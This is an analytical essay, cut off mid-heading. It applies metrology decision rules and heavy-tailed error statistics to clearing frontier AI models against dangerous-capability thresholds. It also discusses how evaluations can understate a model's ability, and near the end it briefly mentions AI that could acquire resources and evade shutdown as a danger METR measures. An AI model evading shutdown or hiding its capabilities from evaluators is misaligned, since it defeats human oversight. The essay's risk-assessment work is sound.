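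Under guarded acceptance, the acceptance limit lies inside the tolerance limit, most often by the expanded uncertainty at k = 2. An item that passes then has at most a 2.3% chance of being over the limit, assuming normal errors. A guard band is "basically a safety factor", in the words of ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019). (ILAC is the global association of the bodies that accredit laboratories.)

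The margin can also go on the other side of the limit, so that clear evidence of a violation is required before anyone acts. This is called guarded rejection. If police want to be 99.9% sure that a motorist has broken a limit of 100 km/h, and their radar has a relative standard uncertainty of 2%, JCGM calculates that they should wait for a reading of 107 km/h.

JCGM calls the probability of a false pass the consumer's risk, because the buyer often bears the consequences of that mistake. The probability of a false fail is the producer's risk, because the producer cannot sell the item. Simple acceptance is also called "shared risk", because both sides have agreed, at least implicitly, to accept the consequences. In ILAC's scheme, the customer who receives the verdict specifies the rule and takes on its risk.

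These arrangements do not carry over to a catastrophic capability threshold. The developer runs the test, chooses the rule and bears most of the burden of false alarms, while the public would bear most of the harm from a false clearance and has not agreed to any of this. This makes it more important to follow ILAC's requirement that the parties agree on the rule before anyone measures, because a result can pass with one guard band and fail with a larger one. A developer that picks its margin after seeing the score can often find one that gives the result it wants.

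ILAC also allows verdicts between pass and fail. An item gets a "conditional pass" if its measured value falls inside the guard band. With a guard band of two standard uncertainties, Claude Opus 4's uplift ratio would have received a conditional pass, but Anthropic in effect treated the result as a fail.

### The risk for one item and the average over many

A 2% risk can be either specific or global. The specific risk is the chance that a particular item is bad, given its measured value. The global risk is an average over everything the factory produces.

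JCGM illustrates the global risk with a manufacturer of ball bearings. Each bearing's wobble must stay below 2 micrometres, and 4.2% of the bearings exceed that. The test has a standard uncertainty of 0.25 micrometres. The manufacturer wants no more than 0.1% of production to be bad and still pass. A guard band of 1.3 standard uncertainties achieves this, because few bearings are near the limit. But on JCGM's assumptions, a bearing that measures exactly at the acceptance limit has about a 3% chance of being bad, 30 times the 0.1% average across production. ILAC gives a more extreme case, where an instrument meets a 2% global criterion while its own specific risk is close to 50%.

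Calculating a global risk requires a stable production process with a known spread. AI developers release a few models a year and intend each to be more capable than the last, so they have to use the specific risk. The total risk across models still matters to the public. If developers cleared 20 models in a year, each exactly at the edge of a k = 2 guard band and with independent errors, there would be a 37% chance that at least one was over its threshold.

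### The cost rule

JCGM calls the choice of acceptance limits a "business or policy decision" and leaves the economics to others. The basic calculation is short.

Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold. Let L be the cost of a false clearance, meaning the extra loss from clearing a model that is over, compared with treating it as over. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, meaning the extra loss from treating a model as over when it is not. Clearing the model has an expected cost of p × L, and treating it as over has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. The developer should treat the threshold as crossed when

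p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

The cutoff for p depends only on the ratio of L to C. If a false clearance is 19 times as costly as a false alarm, the developer should clear a model only when p is at most 1/20, or 5%. A one-sided 95% bound therefore implies a ratio of 19, even if the person who chose it had no ratio in mind. The table gives the implied ratio for other rules. Its last column uses the earlier example of a test with a threshold of 60% and a standard uncertainty of 5 points.

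| Ratio L/C | Largest acceptable p | Normal factor k | Highest score that clears | Rule that implies the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 60% | Simple acceptance |
| 19 | 5% | 1.64 | 51.7% | One-sided 95% bound |
| 43 | 2.3% | 2 | 50% | Guard band at k = 2 |
| 740 | 0.135% | 3 | 45% | "3 sigma" rule in ILAC's list |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.1 | 44.5% | |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 3.7 | 41.4% | |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 4.8 | 36.2% | |

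A convention can change the implied ratio without anyone discussing how bad each error is. In 2012, JCGM described ISO 14253-1, a standard for inspecting manufactured parts, as having a default guard band of two standard uncertainties. ILAC lists about 1.66 for the 2017 edition, which lowers the implied ratio from 43 to about 19. By contrast, police in the speeding example who insist on 99.9% certainty are treating a wrongful ticket as 999 times worse than a missed speeder.

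Based on the uplift trial alone, there was about a 30% chance that Opus 4's true ratio exceeded 2.8. Under the rule, clearing the model would have made sense only if a false clearance were less than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Hardly anyone would defend that assumption for a biological weapons threshold.

The coverage factor k grows slowly as the stakes rise. Raising the cost ratio from 1,000 to 1,000,000 increases k by only about half, so a rough idea of the costs is enough to get a usable k. This advantage depends on normal errors and a well-known u. With few degrees of freedom, the t factors for the same probabilities are several times larger.

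L is an expected loss, so equating it with the cost of a catastrophe overstates it. Most models that cross a threshold would presumably never cause one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with a model's help. Suppose, for illustration, that such a weapon would do $10 trillion of damage and that a false alarm costs $100 million. L is then 0.01% of $10 trillion, or $1 billion, so the ratio of L to the cost of a false alarm is only 10 and k is 1.3. If an over-threshold model added 1% to the risk, the ratio would be 1,000 and k would be 3.1. Someone who wants a large k at a danger threshold therefore has to argue both that crossing it adds a substantial probability of disaster and that the disaster would be terrible.

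Better tests can improve p, but they don't give a value for L. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) presents a mathematical model of dangerous-capability testing that, by design, leaves out the harms such capabilities could cause.

### Why a confidence interval does not supply p

The p in the cost rule is a degree of belief, so it depends on prior knowledge as well as the test. JCGM acknowledges that the usual analysis leaves out prior knowledge, on the implicit assumption that there is too little of it to affect the decision.

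When prior knowledge is not meagre, JCGM combines it with the measurement by weighting each according to its precision. If the prior estimate is y₀ with standard uncertainty u₀, the measured value is yₘ with standard uncertainty uₘ, and both are normal, then the combined estimate and its uncertainty are

y = (y₀/u₀² + yₘ/uₘ²) / (1/u₀² + 1/uₘ²)

u = u₀uₘ / √(u₀² + uₘ²)

Take the model that scores 50% with u = 5 points against a threshold of 60%. Suppose the developer had predicted a score of 65% from the results of earlier models, also with a standard uncertainty of 5 points. The two estimates get equal weight, so the combined estimate is 57.5% with an uncertainty of 3.5 points, which is only 0.71 standard uncertainties below the threshold. A prediction of 45% would have given a combined estimate of 47.5%, which is 3.5 standard uncertainties below.

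| Prediction before the test | Chance of crossing before the test | Chance after a score of 50% | Largest L/C at which clearing makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not stated | 2.3% | 43 |
| 65% ± 5 points | 84% | 24% | 3.2 |
| 45% ± 5 points | 0.13% | 0.02% | 4,900 |

All three rows have the same test result and 95% interval, but the chance that the model is over the threshold differs by a factor of more than 1,000 between the last two. If the costs required a ratio of 1,000, the developer should clear the model only in the last row.

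A one-sided interval also gives only a limit on p. If a 95% interval lies entirely below the threshold, p is at most 5%, given the same assumption about prior knowledge. That limit is low enough when the ratio is 19. At a ratio of 1,000, the developer needs to know whether p is below 0.1%, and can't work that out from the interval without also knowing the shape of the distribution.

An optimistic developer could use a prior to make p too low. The prediction of 45% ± 5 points in the last row is as precise as the test, and had almost settled the result before the test began. A reasonable precaution would be to publish p with and without the prior, and to require stronger evidence for a prior that lowers p than for one that raises it. When each model is more capable than the last and the previous one came close to the threshold, an honestly chosen prior will usually raise p.

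### What a false alarm costs

The cost rule can justify almost any margin if C is small enough, so it matters what goes into C. In ordinary metrology, false alarms are common. In one of JCGM's examples, a factory inspects resistors, 10% of which are out of tolerance, using a guard band of only half a standard uncertainty. The inspection rejects 16 of every 100 resistors, and 7 of those 16 are good. ILAC points out that customers often think only about false passes until an instrument comes back marked "Failed" and they have to investigate their own products, which can lead to expensive recalls.

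A false alarm delays the benefits of an AI model, and some of those benefits may protect against the danger in question. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that a model that can write exploits can also help defenders find and patch flaws. They estimate that public access to a model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm if defenders gained nothing from AI, but $30.7 billion if defensive AI offset 75% of the harm from the simpler kinds of attack. The benefit to defenders therefore lowers L, and losing that benefit during a false alarm raises C.

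A developer that acts whenever p exceeds 0.1% will be wrong about 999 times out of 1,000 in borderline cases. Staff who see so many false alarms may start to treat the safeguards as a formality, which would make the safeguards less effective when an alarm is real. Each false alarm would then raise C, and an alarm would no longer prevent all of L.

If a competitor releases a similar model anyway, a careful developer also loses customers and influence after a false alarm, and a correct alarm prevents less harm than it otherwise would. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds because, they argue, a company that adopts weaker trigger conditions puts pressure on the others to match it. In their example from April 2026, evaluators tested two models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs, and OpenAI classified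 it as "High" risk and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 runs but crossed no formal cyber threshold, because Anthropic's policy did not contain one.

These costs are real, but they change k less than one might expect. If they made C ten times as large, the ratio would fall from 10,000 to 1,000, and k would fall from 3.7 to 3.1. The ratio would have to fall to 43 to justify k = 2.

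### When the loss depends on the overshoot

The simple rule assigns the same loss L to every crossing, but a model one point over the threshold is presumably less dangerous than one 30 points over. Replacing p × L with the expected loss over all possible true values corrects this by giving large overshoots more weight than small ones.

The effect depends heavily on the tails of the error distribution. Suppose again that the model scores 50%, two standard uncertainties below the threshold. If the errors are normal and the model is actually over the threshold, it is over by 1.9 points on average. At three standard uncertainties below, the average overshoot is 1.4 points. Wider margins therefore guard against smaller overshoots, so L in the rule should be the loss from a narrow crossing, which could be modest.

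With the t-distribution for five observations, the average overshoot is 5.2 points at a margin of two standard uncertainties and 6.4 points at three, so the failures that remain with a wider margin are now larger on average, though rare. If the tails are heavy enough and the losses rise steeply enough, the expected loss has no finite value, and the cost rule would give no answer.

Harm may not rise smoothly with the score either. Anterola and colleagues model a biological attack as a chain of stages, such as acquiring materials, formulating the agent and delivering it, and multiply the probabilities of success at each stage. Large improvements at the stages that mainly require information may add little risk while the physical stages remain very hard. If automation makes the physical stages easier, the same improvements become much more dangerous. An overshoot of five points on a written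 test could therefore lead to very different losses in different years.

### Counting caution twice

The threshold may already include a safety margin. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises designing thresholds with adequate margins of safety for uncertainties in estimating and mitigating risk. An evaluator who then adds a guard band may be allowing for the same uncertainty twice. ILAC warns that in ordinary testing, when a published standard governs the test, the limit often has a guard band built in, which makes further guard banding unnecessary.

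Whether a limit already contains a safety margin can decide whether a model passes. Anthropic's uplift limit was 2.8, but Anthropic expected significant added risk only from a ratio of 5. On a logarithmic scale, Opus 4 was 0.5 standard uncertainties below 2.8 and 3.7 below 5, so it fails against 2.8 at any usual confidence level but passes against 5 at well over 99%. If serious danger begins at 2.8, Opus 4 needed a guard band below that limit. If the danger begins at 5 and 2.8 already contains a safety margin, the full guard band below 2.8 was at least partly redundant.

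Whether two margins overlap depends on which errors they cover. A margin in the threshold usually covers uncertainty about how much harm a given ability would cause, while a guard band covers errors in measuring the ability. JCGM separates the two, recognising that the people who set a limit may be unsure about the consequences of a wrong decision but treating the limit as fixed once set.

Even when the two errors are separate, adding their margins is too cautious, because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose both have the same standard uncertainty u and each gets a margin of 2u. The total margin is 4u, but the combined uncertainty is √2 × u, so the effective factor is about 2.8. The implied cost ratio is then about 430, although each margin was chosen to match a ratio of 43. The higher ratio may well suit a catastrophic threshold better, but it results from adding the margins, not from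 a decision about costs. A developer can avoid this by stating which uncertainties the threshold already allows for and applying one factor to the combined uncertainty.

### Deriving thresholds from expected harm

If L matters so much, one could estimate the expected harm first and derive the threshold from it. Koessler and colleagues call this kind of limit a risk threshold. It sets the highest acceptable probability for a harm of a given severity. Other industries already use risk thresholds. Under US aviation guidance, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. UK regulators consider a nuclear plant's risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000 per year.

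A risk threshold also gives a coverage factor without requiring a value for C. Suppose society accepted an added risk of catastrophe of one in a million per year, and an over-threshold model would add a risk of one in a thousand. The developer could then clear a model only if p was at most one in a thousand, which gives k = 3.1. The cost of false alarms still matters because it affects what risk society will accept, and Koessler and colleagues list mitigation costs among the trade-offs involved in setting a risk threshold.

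The paper argues that with risk thresholds, companies could allocate safety resources more consistently and would find it harder to decide after the fact that whatever risk they had found was acceptable. A capability threshold alone does not ensure that risk stays at an acceptable level. Yet the paper recommends that, for now, companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set them. It describes AI risk estimates as highly unreliable and warns that a binding limit would give companies an incentive to produce artificially low ones. It also argues that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set the limits.

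Anterola and colleagues estimate how much harm AI adds each year. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, with and without AI, and add up the differences. Their estimate for cyberattacks is $67.9 billion a year, far above the $1 billion in damage that California's SB 53 uses to define a catastrophic risk, although the SB 53 figure is for a single incident. To stay below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows.

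These figures are much less certain than they look. The calculation starts from a global cybercrime cost of $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The other parameters are mostly the authors' judgements, and the result does not account for the uncertainty in any of these inputs. The paper acknowledges this and makes a strong claim only about public access, for which the estimate exceeds the $1 billion reference even at the bottom of the interval.

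Their proposed cyber trigger does not depend on the dollar figures. A model triggers stronger safeguards when the lower confidence bound on its rate of completing the simulated attack is above zero. This resembles guarded rejection, since it requires evidence of the ability before anyone acts. In practice, a single success in the agreed number of runs puts the bound above zero. But a model that succeeds 5% of the time would still fail all of ten runs about 60% of the time. An upper bound would be more appropriate for a threshold where false clearances are the main worry.

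For biology, the paper concludes that the evidence does not yet support a threshold. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check estimates of the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm against experience. The paper describes a possible future threshold, which would apply when the 90th percentile of the simulated increase in an attacker's chance of success exceeded a limit fixed in advance. This amounts to acting when p exceeds 10%, which implies that a false clearance is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The simulation would include more sources of uncertainty than a test score does, so the 10% would be a more complete probability than most. Even so, a ratio of 9 seems low for attacks with mass casualties, and the paper does not justify it.

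Raman and colleagues similarly criticize risk estimates for rare catastrophes in general, which may suggest "a very broad plausible range" rather than a clear line. The cost rule can still be useful when L/C is quite uncertain. Suppose the best estimate of L/C is 10,000 but could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. L/C then lies between 100 and 1,000,000, and k between 2.3 and 4.8. That range is too wide to determine the margin, but all of it is above 2. A developer who wants to keep k = 2 at such a threshold would have to argue that a false clearance costs no more than about 43 times as much as a false alarm, or that the threshold already includes the missing margin.

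## Can the far tails be known well enough to justify a larger factor?

If a false clearance is a thousand to a million times as harmful as a false alarm, the cost rule gives coverage factors between 3.1 and 4.8. Their stated probabilities hold only if the errors still follow the normal curve four or five standard uncertainties from the centre, the region the GUM warns about. An evaluator who uses k = 5 and quotes a risk of 1 in 3.5 million is relying on a part of the curve that no capability test has checked.

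### Bounds that assume no shape

Some confidence remains even if nothing is known about the shape. Cantelli's inequality, published in 1928, applies to every distribution with a finite standard deviation. If the estimate is the mean of the distribution and u is its standard deviation, the chance that the true value is at least k standard uncertainties above the estimate is at most

1 / (1 + k²)

Setting the bound, 1/(1 + k²), to 5% gives k = √19, or about 4.4. For 99.9% confidence, k is √999, or about 32. The cost rule allows a tail probability of at most 1/(1 + L/C), where L is the cost of a false clearance and C the cost of a false alarm. Setting the bound equal to this limit gives k = √(L/C) without any assumption about the distribution's shape. If L/C is 10,000, k must be 100, compared with 3.7 for a normal distribution.

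Most evaluators would be willing to assume that the distribution has a single peak, so that values become steadily less likely on either side of it. The one-sided form of the Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality then reduces the bound to 4/9 of Cantelli's, provided that k is at least 1.29. If the distribution is also symmetric, the bound is 2/(9k²). These are the resulting factors:

| One-sided confidence | Normal | Single peak, symmetric | Single peak | Any shape |
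|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.64 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 9.9 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 15 | 21 | 32 |
| 99.99% | 3.72 | 47 | 67 | 100 |

Assuming only that the error distribution has a single peak, instead of assuming it is normal, makes the margin 1.7 times as wide at 95% confidence and almost seven times as wide at 99.9%. At 99.9%, then, most of the confidence comes from the assumed shape and little from the data. In the running example, with a threshold of 60% and a standard uncertainty of 5 points, 99.9% confidence under the single-peak assumption would require a margin of 105 points, so no model could pass.

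Real errors are probably less extreme than these worst cases. At 95% confidence, the worst case for Cantelli's inequality is a distribution in which the true value is 0.23u below the estimate 95% of the time and 4.4u above it the other 5%. But a capability test could have errors roughly like that if the testers usually brought out a model's full ability and occasionally missed it by a wide margin.

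The bounds are also strict enough to affect a real decision. On the logarithmic scale, Claude Sonnet 4's uplift ratio was 2.57 standard uncertainties below Anthropic's limit. The chance that the true ratio was over the limit is at most 5.8% if the error distribution has a single peak, and at most 13% if it can have any shape, so the trial supports 95% confidence only with a further assumption about the errors. Both figures also assume that the standard uncertainty, u, is exact, which a trial with nine people per group cannot guarantee.

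### How often measurements miss by a lot

Repeated measurements of the same quantity show how errors behave in practice. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) collected about 41,000 measurements of some 3,200 quantities, each with at least five independent measurements and clearly stated uncertainties. They included 5,580 measurements from medical research, 8,469 from particle physics and 12,380 from nuclear physics. Another 14,097 came from interlaboratory comparisons, in which several laboratories measure the same thing, such as a mass standard or a contaminated food sample, without knowing what answer to expect.

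Bailey took every pair of measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference by the pair's combined standard uncertainty, √(u₁² + u₂²). If the errors were normal and the stated uncertainties correct, fewer than one pair in a million would differ by more than five of these units. The observed shares were far higher:

| Share of pairs differing by more than | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
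| Medical research | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Interlaboratory comparisons | 35% | 23% | 12% | 4.2% |
| Normal prediction | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% | practically 0 |

The table counts differences in both directions, so only about half of each figure applies to a one-sided bound. After halving, the medical figure at five units is about 1%, or 35,000 times the normal prediction. Widening the margin also helps much less than it would under a normal distribution, where going from three units to five would cut the share of larger differences by a factor of more than 4,000. In the medical data, the share fell by a factor of less than 4.

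Student's t-distribution with about 2 to 3 degrees of freedom fitted most of the data best. Small samples don't explain such heavy tails, because most of the measurements were based on too much data. Bailey also rejected several other explanations. If researchers had merely understated u by a constant factor, the errors would follow a wider normal curve, without heavy tails. If the cause were journals' preference for striking results, they would have to reject millions of studies for each false result they published at five standard deviations. Old, careless work isn't the cause either, because the interlaboratory data had the heaviest tails and 93% of them were less than 16 years old.

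Bailey's explanation is that researchers fail to find some of their systematic errors. They are more likely to notice large ones, but they can make only a few independent checks, so some large errors go unnoticed. One laboratory in a comparison reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels per kilogram, when the true value was about 31. In 1996 Germany's national metrology institute published a value for the gravitational constant that was 50 standard uncertainties from the accepted one, and finding the wrong assumption behind it took eight years.

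Great care does help. When six leading national laboratories measured physical standards such as length and mass, their results had much lighter tails, with about 10 degrees of freedom. Their chemical analyses, such as measurements of mercury in salmon, had heavier tails, with only about 2. Bailey concludes that even the best work on well-understood quantities will have about 0.1% of results beyond five standard deviations, a thousand times the rate under a normal distribution. The true tails may be heavier, because measurements that share a method can agree and still all be wrong.

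The study is strong evidence against quoting normal probabilities at k = 4 or 5. It is less useful for choosing a replacement, because an evaluator would have to know which of these fields a capability test resembles. At k = 5, the one-sided risk is 0.027% for a t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom and 1.9%, or 70 times as high, for one with 2. An uplift trial compares a group that has help with one that doesn't, as many medical trials do, but this similarity in design is little evidence of what the testers may have overlooked.

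### Why particle physicists ask for five

Particle physics is the best-known field to use a factor as large as 5. Physicists normally claim a discovery only when the signal is at least five standard deviations (5σ) above what they would expect without it. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) traces the reasoning to a 1968 survey by Arthur Rosenfeld. Researchers looked for new particles as bumps in histograms, and Rosenfeld estimated that the field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance alone would create several 4σ bumps every year, but a 5σ bump only about once in 35 years.

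The large factor therefore served mainly to correct for the number of places people looked, which physicists call the look-elsewhere effect. They can now calculate part of this correction. When the ATLAS experiment found the Higgs boson, the signal was 5.9σ at the mass where it appeared, and 5.1σ after allowing for the other masses where a bump could have appeared.

The convention also guards against underestimated systematic errors. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, points out that if such errors dominate and the true uncertainty is twice the stated one, a 5σ result is only a 2.5σ result, and the chance of a fluke is about 20,000 times as large. Statisticians have long been sceptical of the convention, and according to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016), they tease physicists that nobody knows any distribution accurately so far into its tails.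 Lyons concedes that they may well be right about systematic errors. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) calls the threshold "crude protection" and criticises using it for every kind of claim. On this view, a developer could adopt k = 5 as a buffer against unknown errors, but could not also claim a risk of 1 in 3.5 million.

Lyons would rather address doubtful systematic errors directly than raise the standard for every result. He passes on a suggestion from the physicist Bob Cousins that experimenters work out how much larger the systematic errors would have to be for the result to fail, and then judge whether errors of that size are plausible. A version of this check is easy to apply to the uplift trial and seems more informative than a larger k would be. Sonnet 4 would no longer clear at 95% on the logarithmic scale if the true u were 44%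 larger than the estimate, and a correlation of only 0.1 between participants in the same group would make it 41% larger.

The 5σ convention is a poor precedent for clearing a model, because physicists require 5σ only to claim a discovery. To exclude a particle, they accept 95% confidence, or 1.645σ. Grosso and colleagues attribute the difference to the consequences of being wrong. A false discovery can send a whole field in the wrong direction, whereas someone will eventually find a wrongly excluded particle with more data. Clearing a model resembles excluding a particle because the developer claims that an ability is absent, but a false clearance may do harm that no later measurement can undo. A developer who follows the physicists' reasoning would therefore set a strict standard for clearing a model.

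Exclusions in physics also need no correction for multiple tests. Grosso and colleagues cite a proof that the correction depends on how many of the tested hypotheses can be true at once. A particle has only one mass, so at most one of the exclusions can be false. But an AI model can exceed several thresholds at once, so the chance of at least one false clearance grows with the number of thresholds and the number of models.

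### The neutrinos that seemed faster than light

In September 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy announced that neutrinos from CERN, 730 km away, were arriving earlier than light would. CERN Courier's *OPERA reports time-of-flight anomaly* (2011) gives the result as 60.7 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 6.9 and a systematic uncertainty of 7.4. The combined uncertainty is 10.1 nanoseconds, which puts the result six standard uncertainties from zero. If the errors were normally distributed, the chance of a fluke that large would be about one in a billion.

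The OPERA experimenters had brought in metrologists, measured the distance to within 20 cm, and spent months looking for a fault. When they announced the result, they asked other physicists to scrutinise it. In November they repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos, which removed one possible source of error, and the neutrinos still seemed to arrive early. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011) said this confirmed the accuracy of the timing, but the repeat measurement used the same faulty equipment as the first.

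The main fault was an improperly connected optical cable that carried the time signal to the experiment's master clock. The corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) explains that the bad connection delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds. The team had measured the delay along this route in 2006 and 2007 and knew it to within 1 nanosecond. The connection changed in 2008, so throughout the experiment the assumed delay was wrong by about 73 times its stated uncertainty. An oscillator that ran slightly fast caused a smaller error in the other direction. After correcting both, the team found that the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with statistical and systematic uncertainties of about 7 and 8 nanoseconds, which is consistent with the speed of light.

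Recording more neutrinos would have reduced the statistical uncertainty but left the error in place, so the false result would have looked even more significant. The same would happen in a capability test if the evaluators ran more trials with a prompt that failed to bring out the model's ability.

A measurement with different equipment helped. ICARUS, another experiment in the same laboratory, had its own timing system and recorded just seven neutrinos. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (2012) reports that they arrived 0.3 nanoseconds early, with uncertainties of 4.9 and 9.0 nanoseconds. Few physicists had believed the original result, because it contradicted so much other evidence. Lyons suggests requiring more than 8σ for such a claim. That threshold would have excluded the original result, but a fault 50% larger would have produced a result that met it. Evaluators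 of a new AI model have no theory as reliable as relativity from which to conclude that a reassuring result must be wrong.

### A floor under the stated risk

The neutrino case is an example of a general problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that when experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they really give the probability on the assumption that their analysis is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the analysis is sound, then

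P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts a risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

For a capability threshold, let X mean that the model is over the threshold. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the evaluation is flawed and, if it is, a 10% chance that the model is over. The second term is then 1% × 10% = 0.1%, whatever coverage factor the evaluator uses:

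| Coverage factor k | Risk if the analysis is sound (normal errors) | Risk including a possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.28% | 2.35% |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.23% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.103% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.100% |

Going from k = 2 to k = 3 removes most of the risk, while going from 4 to 5 barely reduces it. The floor also means that a single evaluation can't justify clearing a model if a false clearance would be too much worse than a false alarm. At a risk of 0.1%, clearing the model makes sense only if a false clearance is at most 999 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who thinks it is 10,000 times as bad can't clear the model on this evidence with any value of k.

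Both inputs are guesses, but 1% is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers would still escape retraction. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results.

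Ord and colleagues divide flaws into flaws of theory, model and calculation. In a capability test, the theory might be that a written plan reflects real ability to build a weapon, the model would include the choice of participants and prompts, and the calculation would include the grading. Each can fail separately. The uplift trial has one known flaw in the second category, because it used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4.

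When the stated risk is one in a million, almost any doubt about the analysis raises the estimate, because the true risk can be at most one in a million lower but could be much higher. For a stated risk of 30%, a flaw in the analysis could equally well mean that the true risk is lower.

A more serious problem for the argument, at least as applied here, is that the 10% may depend on k. If a loose cable shifts a result by six standard uncertainties, the shift exceeds the margin at k = 5 but not at k = 10. A wider margin would also protect against an evaluation that moderately understated a model's ability. The 10% floor stays constant only for flaws that make the score uninformative, such as testing the wrong model. For other flaws it falls as k rises, at a rate that depends on how common large flaws are. Bailey's data suggest that this rate is slow, since in medicine the share of pairs that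 disagreed fell only from 2.0% at a distance of five units to 0.3% at ten.

A second analysis lowers the floor much more if it is independent of the first. If two independent evaluations each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.01%, and the floor drops from 0.1% to 0.001%. But independence is hard to achieve. If a tenth of the flaws affect both evaluations, for example because both teams use the same prompts, the floor drops only to about 0.011%. By this argument, a separate team with its own methods is a better use of a developer's money than a much wider margin.

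### When the expected loss has no limit

The arguments so far concern the probability of being over a threshold. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that heavy tails can also make the expected loss unlimited. He considered a society that has to estimate how widely its possible futures are spread from a limited number of observations.

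Let Y be the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, so a very negative Y is a catastrophe. If Y is normal and its spread is known, the probability of a very bad outcome falls faster than the harm grows, so the expected harm is finite. If the spread is unknown, we have to average over normal curves of different widths, weighting each by how plausible the data make it. The average is Student's t-distribution, whose tail follows a power law. Metrology uses t factors for small samples for the same reason. In Weitzman's model, the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially as Y falls, which eventually outpaces any power law, so the expected value is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but it still follows a power law, so the expected value remains infinite with any finite amount of data.

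Weitzman's general result, which he called the "dismal theorem", doesn't require the original distribution to be normal. He used the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption as an indicator of the cost of uncertainty. To keep the numbers finite, he set a minimum level of consumption that depends on how much society would pay to avoid a small chance of its own destruction. According to the theorem, the expected value grows without limit as that amount increases.

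Nordhaus (2010), an economist known for his models of climate policy, replied that the theorem holds only "under limited conditions" on the structure of uncertainty and on risk aversion. These conditions are demanding. The prior for the spread must leave enough weight on very large values, and people's aversion to risk must not fade as consumption approaches zero. The possible damage must also have no known limit, because the expected loss is finite if the worst possible loss is finite.

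Weitzman had anticipated the last point. One can always remove the infinity by imposing a limit, but the answer then depends on a limit that nobody knows how to set. A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the harm from releasing a model is one unit if the test is exactly right, and doubles with each standard uncertainty by which the true ability exceeds the estimate. With normal errors and a known u, the expected harm is 1.27 units, even without a limit. With the t-distribution for five observations, it depends on the limit:

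| Largest possible harm | Contribution to expected harm from cases at the limit |
|---|---|
| About 1,000 units | 0.3 units |
| About 1 million units | 19 units |
| About 1 billion units | 4,000 units |

Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to their mathematical form. That seems the right way to read the theorem for a capability threshold. A test score cannot exceed 100%, and the harm from a pandemic is finite, so the expected loss is not literally infinite. The theorem does not imply any particular k or justify withholding every model, since the same reasoning could apply to the risks of going without a model's benefits. But it does undermine any k that someone derives from an expected loss without stating the largest loss considered. With only five observations, the assumed largest loss can affect the answer more than the test score does.

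## What do the tails of AI capability measurements look like?

Bailey could study tails because researchers had measured the same quantities many times. AI developers replace their models within months, and independent teams seldom measure the same ability of the same model, so capability testing has no comparable record. The fullest published error analysis concerns the time horizon, a measure from METR, a Berkeley research nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own.

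*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon. METR times skilled professionals on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then gives an AI model the same tasks. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The model itself usually finishes much faster. METR uses the horizon to judge two dangers in particular: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and AI that can acquire resources and evade shutdown without human help.

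### How METR calculates an interval

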